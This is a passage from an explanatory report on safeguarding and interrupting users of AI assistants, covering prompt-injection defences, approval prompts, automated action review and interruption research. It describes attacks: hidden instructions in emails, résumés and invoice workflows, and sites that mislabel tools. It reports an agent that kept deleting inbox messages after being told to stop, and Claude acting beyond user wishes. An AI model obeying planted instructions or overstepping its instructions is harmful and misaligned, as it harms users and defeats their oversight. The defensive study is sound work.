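4. Before the planner can read that value or use it in an action with consequences, the software checks it against a source that the attacker can't influence.

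If the second model read the emails that fooled Sonnet 5, it might return the impostor's address. The software would find no match in the user's contact book and reject it. The attacker can make the task fail but can't choose who receives the report.

The team compared the design with an ordinary computer-operating agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier system whose planner writes its plan in advance without seeing the screen. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, the results were:

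| | Successful attacks (65 tasks) | Everyday computer tasks completed without an attack (36 tasks) | Web tasks completed without an attack (99 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 38.5% | 58.3% | 91.9% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 8.3% | 19.2% |
| Seip and colleagues' design | 0% | 38.9% | 49.5% |

The new design is much more useful than CaMeL-CUA, but it still fails about a third of the everyday tasks and nearly half of the web tasks that the ordinary agent could complete. With another planner, Qwen3.8-27B, completion fell from 58.3% to 30.6% on everyday tasks and from 90.9% to 50.5% on web tasks. Successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, or 4.2 times as many when the software could reuse earlier processing.

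Caution about what to uncover may explain some of the lost work. In a test on web pages, the rules that GPT-5.6-Luna wrote exposed none of the outsiders' free text, but they hid 56% of the content that was safe to show. An in-product assistant could probably do better, because the company that built the dashboard knows which database fields contain customers' words and its software wouldn't have to infer this from the screen.

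The design protects against outsiders who try to control the assistant's actions, but it doesn't guarantee confidentiality. The assistant could still post private information in public by mistake. The agent also couldn't complete several of the test tasks, because they required it to act on information from outsiders that it couldn't verify. The same problem can arise when a user asks the assistant to find and buy a laptop that meets certain conditions, since the only evidence that a laptop meets them may be the seller's description. The assistant then has to leave the task unfinished or ask the user to confirm. Seip and colleagues wanted to avoid confirmation requests because people who see too many start to approve them without reading.

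## When should the user have to approve an action?

An approval prompt lets the user stop a bad action before the assistant carries it out, whether the cause is a misunderstanding or an instruction hidden in a page. The prompt helps only if the user reads it and can tell from it what the assistant is about to do.

### Agent Lee's approval step and undo

Cloudflare's proxy lets reads through but blocks writes until the administrator approves them. If the administrator asks Agent Lee to restore the checkout's old route, the proxy classifies the model's script as a write, and the panel shows the administrator the planned change. The model can't skip this step, because the proxy is separate software that holds the key. Czajkowski and colleagues write that the approval prompt "is not a UX courtesy". Telling a model to ask first offers much less protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies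 Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and continued after the researcher told it to stop.

If the old route turns out to be worse, the administrator can ask Agent Lee to undo the change. The assistant then proposes the opposite change as a new write, which needs approval like any other. Cloudflare warns that undo isn't automatic and can't reverse changes made outside Agent Lee. Undoing the change also restores only the setting, and customers who gave up on the checkout in the meantime may not come back.

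### WebMCP's confirmation hints

A browser assistant has no such proxy between it and somebody else's site, but WebMCP lets the site's developers indicate which tools should prompt the user. Chrome for Developers advises them to put `readOnlyHint` on tools that change nothing, which helps the assistant decide when it can act without asking. It also advises putting `consequentialHint` on tools with significant or irreversible effects, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the assistant or the browser can ask first. The draft standard also includes `requestUserInteraction()`, which lets a tool ask for the user's input while running. For example, the shop's route tool might find two earlier versions and ask which one to restore.

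Like WebMCP's label for untrusted text, these hints are only advice, and a malicious site could mark a purchase as read-only. An assistant can safely add a prompt in response to `consequentialHint`, but it shouldn't skip one just because an unfamiliar site labels a tool harmless. A dashboard company that wants to guarantee confirmation has to enforce it on its own server, as Cloudflare does.

### Alternatives to a prompt for every action

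A long repair might need twenty changes, and approving each one would leave the administrator doing much of the work. The administrator could instead approve a plan once. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They probably look harder at plans, but they may also reject a harmless plan because it isn't what they wanted. Plans are less useful in troubleshooting. Before the assistant has looked at the errors, its plan can't be much more specific than "find the fault and fix it", and approving that doesn't settle which route the assistant may change.

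In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested checks partway through a task. Their model estimates how long the user will need to check the work, find an error and correct it, and how long the agent will need to redo the later steps. It then places the checks to minimise the expected total time. In an experiment with 48 people, tasks with these checks took 13.5% less time than tasks with a single check at the end, and 39 people preferred the earlier checks. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks. If the agent sends an email before a check, the user can't recall it at that check.

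Approval for a whole site or session is more convenient but much less precise. When the ChatGPT extension asks whether it may act on a new site, the user's answer alone doesn't distinguish changing a date filter from deleting a server.

Users can also set rules in advance, but they seem reluctant to commit to allowing or forbidding an action. Yan had 35 people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

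In automated review, another model decides whether to approve an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a version that lets the agent read files and edit the current project without review, since the developer can reverse those edits. A second model checks riskier actions. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations or the text of web pages, so neither can persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

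On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, this system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

Products can combine these methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, asked for approval before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

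The right method depends mainly on whether the user can reverse the action and whom it affects. For the shop, a reasonable division would be:

| | Affects only the user | Affects colleagues, customers or outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | Change a chart's date range or save a draft: no prompt, with undo | Edit a shared dashboard: approval of the plan or automated review, with undo |
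| **Hard to reverse** | Delete the user's only copy of a report: one prompt, or a recycle bin | Email customers or pay a refund: approval of the exact message, recipient and amount |

The checkout route falls between the two cells on the right. The administrator can restore the setting in seconds, but a bad route loses orders for as long as it is live, so the change should have its own approval prompt. Undo offers less protection when other people may act on a change before the user reverses it. Similarly, Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automated review for all his own coding but returns to manual approval when the work touches other teams.

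Developers can also make an action easier to reverse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where possible. If the assistant drafts an email to customers instead of sending it, the administrator can review it at leisure. The assistant should ask for approval before an irreversible action, because asking afterwards is "notification rather than control", in the words of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026).

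### Do people read the prompts?

Studies from long before AI assistants give reason to doubt that people consider approval requests carefully. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites Felt and colleagues' 2012 finding that few people noticed or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looks like familiar boilerplate. But Akhawe and Felt showed in 2013 that the effect of a security warning depends strongly on its design.

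Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. They may be approving without reading, or they may be reading carefully and finding that only 3% of the requests are bad. To find out whether users catch bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

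Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six that the review had allowed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. An administrator whose checkout is at risk would probably do better. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

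A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, actions ran under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files, and some reports involved both problems.

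### Can people recognise a bad action?

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. When the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor, the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary.

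The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
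| The same information, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Its advantage over the log could be due to chance, but its improvement over the short description is large. These people were probably more suspicious than ordinary users, because half of what they saw was harmful.

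Yan's experiment found no sign that fewer approval prompts made people more careful. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised an assistant through an imaginary day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group had to approve or block every action, and it blocked 59.6% of those seven. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

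The group that set its own rules blocked about 40% of excessive actions, the lowest share of any group. People in that group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through when a prompt asked them to decide. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause fatigue, and some participants may have welcomed the extra actions. In the first group, for example, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

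People supervising an agent often miss problems when nothing prompts them to check. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of the participants noticed an attack. They conclude that a good warning should interrupt the user's work and be quick to verify.

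In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small programs with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal, and participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They were usually confident even when they missed it. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure doesn't keep people alert for long.

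Supervising an agent helps users avoid some manipulative designs but not others. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did tasks on mock websites designed to manipulate them, half of the tasks alone and half while supervising recordings of Operator. They avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time as supervisors and 33% of the time alone, but they avoided unnecessary registration only 25% of the time as supervisors, compared with 40% alone. Several supervisors looked only at the item the agent had selected. When the agent asked for confirmation, participants almost always checked its work, which suggests that rare, well-timed prompts may be effective.

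Giving users more explanation of an agent's work can make them more confident in wrong results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged whether a computer-use agent had completed research tasks correctly. They spotted 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks differed between the designs. Another 12 people then tested a fuller interface that included the checklist. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much. But people who accepted a wrong result were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the ordinary display (3.6). Green ticks may reassure the user even when the agent has ticked a requirement by mistake.

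### A worked example

Suppose an assistant asks for approval 100 times and 2 of the actions are harmful. The user inspects one prompt in five at random and approves the rest unread. Even if inspection always exposes a harmful action, each harmful action has an 80% chance of being approved. On average, the user approves 1.6 of the 2, and the chance of catching both is 4%.

Now suppose the software prompts only for the 10 riskiest actions, which include both harmful ones. Inspecting all 10 prompts takes half the effort of the 20 inspections the user was already making, and it reduces the expected number of harmful actions approved to zero. If the user still inspects only one prompt in five, that number stays at 1.6.

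More generally, the expected number of harmful actions carried out is 2 × (1 − *s* × *c*), where *s* is the chance that a harmful action triggers an approval request and *c* is the chance that the user then stops it. The table uses two rates from the studies above: the 55% of harmful requests that people approved from a short description, and the 17% that Anthropic's automated review missed.

| Prompts and user | *s* | *c* | Harmful actions carried out |
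|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, one in five inspected | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 riskiest, one in five inspected | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 riskiest, all inspected and every harmful action recognised | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 riskiest, user approves 55% of harmful requests | 1 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| The same user, but the software overlooks 17% of harmful actions | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.25 |

Even the last case is better than showing 100 prompts when people inspect one in five. In this example, fewer prompts reduce harm as long as *s* × *c* is above 0.2. An imperfect filter can therefore still help if people pay more attention to the remaining prompts, though Yan's results suggest they may not.

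### The case for fewer prompts and the case against

The best argument for fewer prompts is that each one uses some of the user's limited attention, besides interrupting their work. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models attention this way and shows how an attacker could exploit the limit by flooding the reviewer with requests. This result still needs to be tested with people. Too many prompts also lead people to turn them all off, including the useful ones.

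Users can approve fewer actions themselves without supervising the agent less. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to save their attention for when something looks wrong.

But when a filter misses a harmful action, the action runs before anyone has a chance to stop it. Filters that judge actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps, as with the auditor's file. The user may also have reasons to object that depend on information the software lacks. Moving the shop's sale by a day is easy to reverse and might look routine, but the administrator may know that the advertisements have already gone out.

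An approval prompt also creates a record that the user agreed. That record can protect the software company more than the user, since an administrator who clicks "approve" for the sixtieth time that day is logged as having made a decision. Creating this record is a poor reason to keep prompts that people don't read.

For a dashboard, the evidence favours dropping prompts for reads and for changes that affect only the user and are easy to reverse. It supports dropping them much less strongly when an action reaches customers or can't be reversed. Those actions should be rare enough that prompting for each one won't interrupt the user too often, and the prompt should state the effect ("This sends all checkout traffic to the version from before 11:52") as well as the command. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its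 plans, but it still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include a live checkout.

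## What does an interruption cost?

An approval prompt that takes three seconds to answer can take up much more of the user's time. Suppose the administrator is working down a list of customers whose orders failed, refunding each one, when the assistant asks for permission to restore the route. After approving the request, the administrator may have to work out which customer was next and whether the last refund went through.

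### From the alert back to the task

An interruption has four parts: an alert arrives, the person switches to it, deals with the interrupting task, and then resumes the old one. Researchers call the extra time needed to resume the old task resumption lag. A developer who measures only how long users take to click "approve" will miss this lag.

Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, measured these parts in ordinary office work. They logged 2,267 hours of activity by 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks. The employees received about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts an hour. They opened the relevant program within 15 seconds of 41% of the email alerts and 71% of the instant-message alerts.

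Once users had switched to the mail or messaging program, they often stayed to check other mail or moved on to other programs. They were away for about nine and a half minutes on average after an email alert and eight after a message. When they had responded to the alert at once, they took another 16 and a half minutes to settle back into the old task after an email and 11 after a message. After 27% of alerts, they took more than two hours to get back to the window they had been using.

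The study found that one small interruption tends to lead to others, and that people underestimated how long they spent on them. These findings are more useful than the 26-minute figure, which doesn't mean that every email alert wastes 26 minutes. Answering email was part of these people's jobs, and those interviewed said they checked it out of habit anyway. The study also had no comparison period without alerts. A few very long absences pull up the averages (the 16-and-a-half-minute figure has a standard deviation of 27 minutes), so most returns were probably quicker.

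People returned sooner to windows that were still mostly visible than to those hidden behind other windows. Iqbal and Horvitz suggest that a visible window acts as a reminder, though people may also leave a window in view because they plan to come back soon.

### Losing one's place

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) tested how short an interruption could be and still make someone lose track of the next step in a procedure. In the experiment, 300 students made a repeating series of seven choices about symbols on a screen, in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. At U, for example, the student decided whether a character was underlined or italic, and at R whether it was red or yellow. Nothing on the screen indicated which step came next. About every six steps, the symbols disappeared and the student had to type a few characters before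 continuing.

For 200 of the students, these interruptions lasted 4.4 seconds on average. Immediately afterwards, they did the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% otherwise. The other 100 typed only two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, and their error rate still rose from 2.0% to 4.3%. In both groups the effect was gone one step later. When students remembered the right step, such as judging the colour, they did it as accurately as before.

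The shorter interruptions lasted about as long as one ordinary step, so the students' memory of their place had no more time than usual to fade. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attending to one step helps keep related steps active in memory, and that looking at something else stops this.

After the longer interruptions, students repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one, while in uninterrupted work skipping was more common. An administrator who repeats a step while issuing refunds pays the same customer twice. Skipping a step can be far worse. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes an airline crew in Detroit that was interrupted by air traffic control during the preflight checklist. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off without setting the flaps correctly, and crashed.

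Many other experiments have found delays after an interruption but no extra errors. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes Cardiff University research in which people doing a seven-step computer task took longer to complete the next step after a five-second interruption. But in the UNRAVEL task, the longer interruptions slowed the next step by only about 0.3 seconds, and the shorter ones had no measurable effect on speed.

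Altmann and colleagues think the screen may explain the difference. Many of the earlier tasks had richer displays, so people could work out where they had been, which took time but prevented mistakes. The students had only their memory. If this is right, marking each completed refund on the shop's dashboard could replace some errors with short delays.

### Slower or faster?

In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. All 50 participants had the same work to do: 18 short main tasks in a web browser and 12 interrupting tasks, such as choosing a headline for a news story. For half the participants, each interrupting task appeared midway through a main task, in a window that covered it. For the other half, it appeared just after they finished a main task.

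The people interrupted midway took longer over those tasks than over the ones they did without interruption. These times leave out the interrupting task itself:

| Main task | Without interruption | With interruption | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words in a table | 15.3 s | 19.3 s | 27% |
| Adding four numbers mentally | 31.5 s | 39.1 s | 24% |
| Ticking matching words | 16.2 s | 18.9 s | 16% |
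| Answering questions about a tournament chart | 34.7 s | 38.3 s | 10% |
| Reading a passage and answering questions | 45.9 s | 49.3 s | 7% |
| Filling in a form | 31.3 s | 32.4 s | 3% |

Bailey and Konstan found that interruptions tended to disrupt harder tasks more, but difficulty explains only part of the pattern. Participants ranked reading as the second-hardest task, but it slowed by only 7%. Adding and counting, which slowed the most, require people to keep a running total in their heads, whereas the answers in a half-finished form stay on the screen. This fits the idea that people recover more easily when they can see where they left off.

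When the interrupting task came between main tasks, it caused no significant slowdown. The group interrupted midway through a main task made about twice as many errors (0.22 per task compared with 0.11) and found the interruptions more annoying. Anxiety rose by 11.7 points in that group and 6.3 in the other, on a scale from 20 to 80.

The extra errors were just as common in the uninterrupted tasks. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expected an interruption held back some of their attention for it. An assistant that often interrupts might therefore cause mistakes even when it is silent.

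Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, got a result that seems to contradict this. They asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a personnel manager clearing an inbox after a holiday. Each person answered one set of 12 emails without interruption and two sets while someone playing a supervisor interrupted every two minutes by phone or instant message. The supervisor asked about personnel in one of the interrupted sets and, in the other, about unrelated matters such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

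People took 22.8 minutes to write their emails without interruptions, 20.3 minutes when a supervisor interrupted with related questions and 20.6 minutes with unrelated ones, not counting the time spent on the questions. The interrupted people made no more errors and were just as polite. Their emails were 4% to 7% shorter, but they took about 10% less time, so writing less was only part of the reason they finished sooner. They also reported more frustration, time pressure and effort, and rated their stress at more than 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions. Mark and colleagues think people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose to interruptions.

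Both results can be true because they come from different comparisons. In their table, Bailey and Konstan compared interrupted and uninterrupted tasks done by the same people in the same session. If those people hurried throughout, they would have done both kinds of task faster, and the comparison would not show it. Mark and colleagues compared whole sets of emails, so their times include any hurrying. Bailey and Konstan found no significant difference between their two groups in overall time on the main tasks, but people vary so much in speed that a study of 50 could easily miss a difference.

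The two teams also counted different mistakes. Typing errors and misspelled names stay visible in a draft, where the writer can catch them, but a person who loses count of some words has nothing to check. In both experiments, people had been told to work quickly and went straight back to the main task. The Microsoft employees were free to do other things after an alert, which is probably the main reason their delays lasted minutes instead of seconds.

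For the shop, the extra stress probably matters more than the two minutes saved. Hurrying for twenty minutes during an outage may be fine, but the email experiment can't show how people would cope with such interruptions every day.

### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

McFarlane distinguishes four methods of deciding when an interruption reaches the user, and compared them in an experiment with 36 people. They played a video game in which they moved a stretcher to catch people jumping from a building, and had to fit in a second task, matching coloured shapes. The dashboard examples below assume that the assistant needs approval for a change while the administrator is issuing refunds:

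| Method | In the experiment | In a dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The matching task appeared at once and hid the game | The request covers the refund form until the administrator answers |
| Negotiated | A brief flash announced the task, and the player chose when to open it | A badge appears on the chat panel, and the administrator opens it when ready |
| Mediated | Software usually held the task back while several people were falling | Software holds the request until the administrator has submitted the current refund |
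| Scheduled | The game gave way to any waiting tasks every 25 seconds | The panel presents all waiting requests once an hour |

The negotiated method produced the best overall performance. People completed the matching tasks slightly more promptly with the immediate method, so McFarlane recommends it only where small differences in timing are critical. The game never paused, and a new matching task arrived every three or four seconds on average. These conditions are closer to air traffic control than to most dashboard work, where a task such as filling in a refund form can wait.

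Negotiation also takes effort, and McFarlane cites earlier research in which users sometimes preferred an immediate interruption to deciding when to accept one. A user may forget the badge. With mediation, software decides when to interrupt, but the user then has to monitor that software.

The case for mediation rests largely on breakpoints, the moments between two units of work. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, waiting for a breakpoint delayed the interrupting task by no more than a few seconds and avoided most of the harm. They recommend limiting the wait, with a shorter limit for urgent information. If the broken checkout loses an order every ten seconds, holding the request for 30 seconds while the administrator finishes a refund loses three orders, and holding it for an hour loses 360. A message that last week's sales chart is ready can wait until the refunds are done.

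Breakpoints are hard to detect. Participants in that experiment clicked "finished" after each task, which gave the software an exact signal for when to step in. A dashboard can detect that someone has submitted a form, but not that they have finished thinking about a chart. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, looked for suitable moments within a task by modelling how people divide it into separate events. A dashboard company could model a routine like refunds this way, but troubleshooting is harder to model because it takes a different course each time.

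### When the user waits for the assistant

Assistants also create the reverse problem, in which the user waits for the assistant. The administrator types "Why is this failing?" and has nothing to do for the next minute or two while the assistant investigates. They open their email and then have to remember to come back.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call these gaps "micro-waits" in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used AI agents every day. Eleven said they switched to other work while waiting, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Ten said they often watched the agent. Nobody could choose an activity of the right length, because the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", one said. Those who watched sometimes caught a mistake, such as an agent looking in the wrong folder, but mostly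 found the agent's running record of its reasoning hard to follow.

The team then built Sidecar, a browser extension that adds a second chat beside the agent's. This second chat can read what the agent is doing but can't change the work. The user can ask it questions or use it to draft the next request. Below the chat, Sidecar lists ideas to explore and decisions the agent has made without being told to. An early version showed these on cards that appeared and vanished, but the cards were too distracting, so the final version keeps the panel in place and changes only the text.

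Sixteen people from a large technology company each did two 15-minute tasks with an agent, one with Sidecar and one without. Half of them made short videos and half built small web applications. The researchers recorded 119 waits, with a median length of 76 seconds without Sidecar and 72 with it. The ratings are medians on a seven-point scale:

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
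| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented | 6 | 3 |
| Progress on the task while waiting | 2 | 5 |
| Involvement in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 |

Without Sidecar, people texted, shopped, read lunch menus and answered their managers' questions. Ten of the 16 weren't happy with how they had spent the time. Six described a second interruption, when they had to leave the side task to check whether the agent had finished or needed something. Pu and colleagues call this divided monitoring. In the usual account of interruptions, a person leaves one task, does another and then has difficulty resuming the first. Someone waiting for an agent has to keep both tasks in mind, because the agent may finish, stall or ask a question at any moment.

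Sidecar also helped six people notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and stepped in. But the extra thinking was tiring. One participant was still following up a suggestion when the next one arrived, and described a loop of thinking ahead about thinking ahead. A designer without a coding background received suggestions about algorithms, which she had been happy to leave to the agent. Participants opened 45 of the 112 suggestions.

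The experiment is good evidence that a side panel can keep people on task, at least for an hour in a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the panel helps them work better, since the researchers didn't measure the quality of the finished videos and applications. Five participants mentioned the tool's novelty, and nobody had a real stake in the result. The browser figures also leave out some distraction, because a person could stay on the agent's tab while looking at their phone, as one participant did.

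A simpler remedy would be to tell users how long the wait will be, which participants repeatedly asked for. Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict the wait, but its estimates were too inaccurate and tended to be too high. They suspect that an agent's running time is hard to predict because agents branch and backtrack.

The wait is riskier when the assistant needs approval partway through. If it finds the bad route after 40 seconds while the administrator is answering email, the checkout stays broken until they look back. A sound or browser notification would help, even though it would interrupt the email, because the administrator is waiting for this message.

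### From laboratory alerts to a chat panel

None of these experiments tested a chat panel beside a live dashboard. The effect on memory probably applies there too, since typing two letters was enough to produce it and an approval prompt requires at least as much attention. Waiting for a breakpoint should also help with prompts that cover the page, as Bailey and Konstan's windows did. The benefit is less certain for messages that appear quietly in a side panel, because the user can ignore them. Still, many of Pu and colleagues' participants paid more attention to Sidecar than to the agent's code, so even a quiet panel can attract attention.

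Unlike an email alert, a panel keeps the dashboard visible and lets the user answer a request without opening an inbox full of other things to do. That may prevent the long detours Iqbal and Horvitz recorded, though their study can't confirm it.

It is also unclear whether a request about the user's current work is less disruptive than one about something else. In Mark and colleagues' experiment, related questions caused about as much stress as unrelated ones, but the related questions only shared a topic with the emails. A request to confirm the setting the administrator is editing is closer to being part of the task, and might be less disruptive.

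The experiments provide even less evidence about how the interruption affects the approval itself. Bailey and Konstan's participants finished the interrupting tasks about 15% faster when interrupted midway through a main task, perhaps because they wanted to get back to it. The difference was only marginally significant, but an administrator in the middle of a refund could easily rush an approval for the same reason. If that let through a bad change to the checkout, it would matter much more than a few seconds lost on the refund.

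## When should the assistant speak without being asked?

While the administrator is issuing refunds and not looking at the error chart, errors start to climb again. An assistant that waits for questions will stay silent, because the administrator doesn't know there is anything to ask. An assistant that speaks unprompted could point out the errors at once, but if it has spent the morning suggesting shortcuts and unused features, the administrator may have stopped reading its messages.

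### Clippy and Lumière

Researchers use the term "proactive assistance" for help that the user didn't request. The best-known example is Microsoft's Office Assistant, which came with Office 97. It usually appeared as an animated paper clip, and people called it Clippy. It answered typed questions, but it also monitored what people did and offered help unprompted. When someone began a Word document with "Dear", it said they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Many users found it irritating. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP and left it out of Office 2007.

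The Office Assistant grew out of Lumière, a Microsoft research project that began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study in which people worked on spreadsheet tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The experts didn't know what the tasks were, and although they could sometimes work out what a user was trying to do, they were usually unsure. When they guessed wrong, users often took the advice seriously anyway and tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they were right and sent more of the same advice. With practice, the experts gave advice less readily, broke it into small steps and worded it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

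The team then built a program that estimated the probability that a user needed help. Its evidence included whether the user had searched through several menus, paused after a burst of activity or undone a recent action. Recent actions counted for more than old ones.

In a simplified version for the shop's dashboard, if the administrator wants help at 10% of the moments when the software checks, the odds are 1 to 9. A long pause is three times as likely when the administrator wants help as when they don't, so it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Searching through the menus is five times as likely when they want help, so it raises the odds further to 15 to 9, a probability of 62.5%. This calculation treats the two clues as independent. Lumière's model also allowed for the user's expertise, the difficulty of the task and the chance that the user had paused because they were distracted.

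The Office Assistant kept only part of the Lumière design. It used similar probabilistic reasoning to interpret typed questions, but simpler rules triggered its unprompted offers. It kept no lasting profile of the user's skill, and it didn't weigh the likely benefit of an offer against the disruption it would cause. Clippy's failure is therefore good evidence against using simple rules to decide when to interrupt people, but weak evidence about how the full Lumière design would have worked.

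### How sure should the assistant be?

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives a rule for when software should act on a guess about the user's goal. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the software either acts or does nothing, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

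- Acting: *p* × *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no goal)
- Doing nothing: *p* × *u*(nothing, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(nothing, no goal)

Only two differences matter for the choice. The gain, *B*, is how much better it is to act than to do nothing when the user has the goal. The loss, *C*, is how much worse it is to act when the user doesn't. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

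*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose the assistant could open a diagnosis of the errors on top of whatever the administrator is doing. If this gains 4 points when the administrator wants it and loses 6 when they don't, the threshold is 6 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. At a probability of 70%, opening it gains 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 point on average. At 50%, it loses 1 point on average. In the example above, the pause alone (25%) wouldn't justify opening the diagnosis, but the pause and the menu search together (62.5%) just would.

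The threshold changes with the stakes. If the checkout is losing orders and a timely diagnosis would gain 54 points, the assistant should act at any probability above 10%. If an unrequested change to a live route would gain 4 points if right and lose 396 if wrong, the threshold is 99%. Few guesses are that certain, so the assistant should get approval before making such a change.

Horvitz includes a third choice, which is to ask the user. Suppose a question costs 1 point of attention whatever the answer. Asking first then gains 3 points if the administrator wants the diagnosis and loses 1 if they don't. Compared with staying silent, the choices are worth:

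| Probability that the user wants the help | Stay silent | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | −0.2 | −4 |
| 50% | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 70% | 0 | +1.8 | +1 |
| 90% | 0 | +2.6 | +3 |

With these numbers, the assistant should stay silent below 25%, ask between 25% and about 83%, and act above that. But if the question interrupts a half-finished refund and subtracts 3 points, asking is never the best choice, and the threshold for acting returns to 60%. Asking first is a good compromise only if the user can easily ignore or answer the question.

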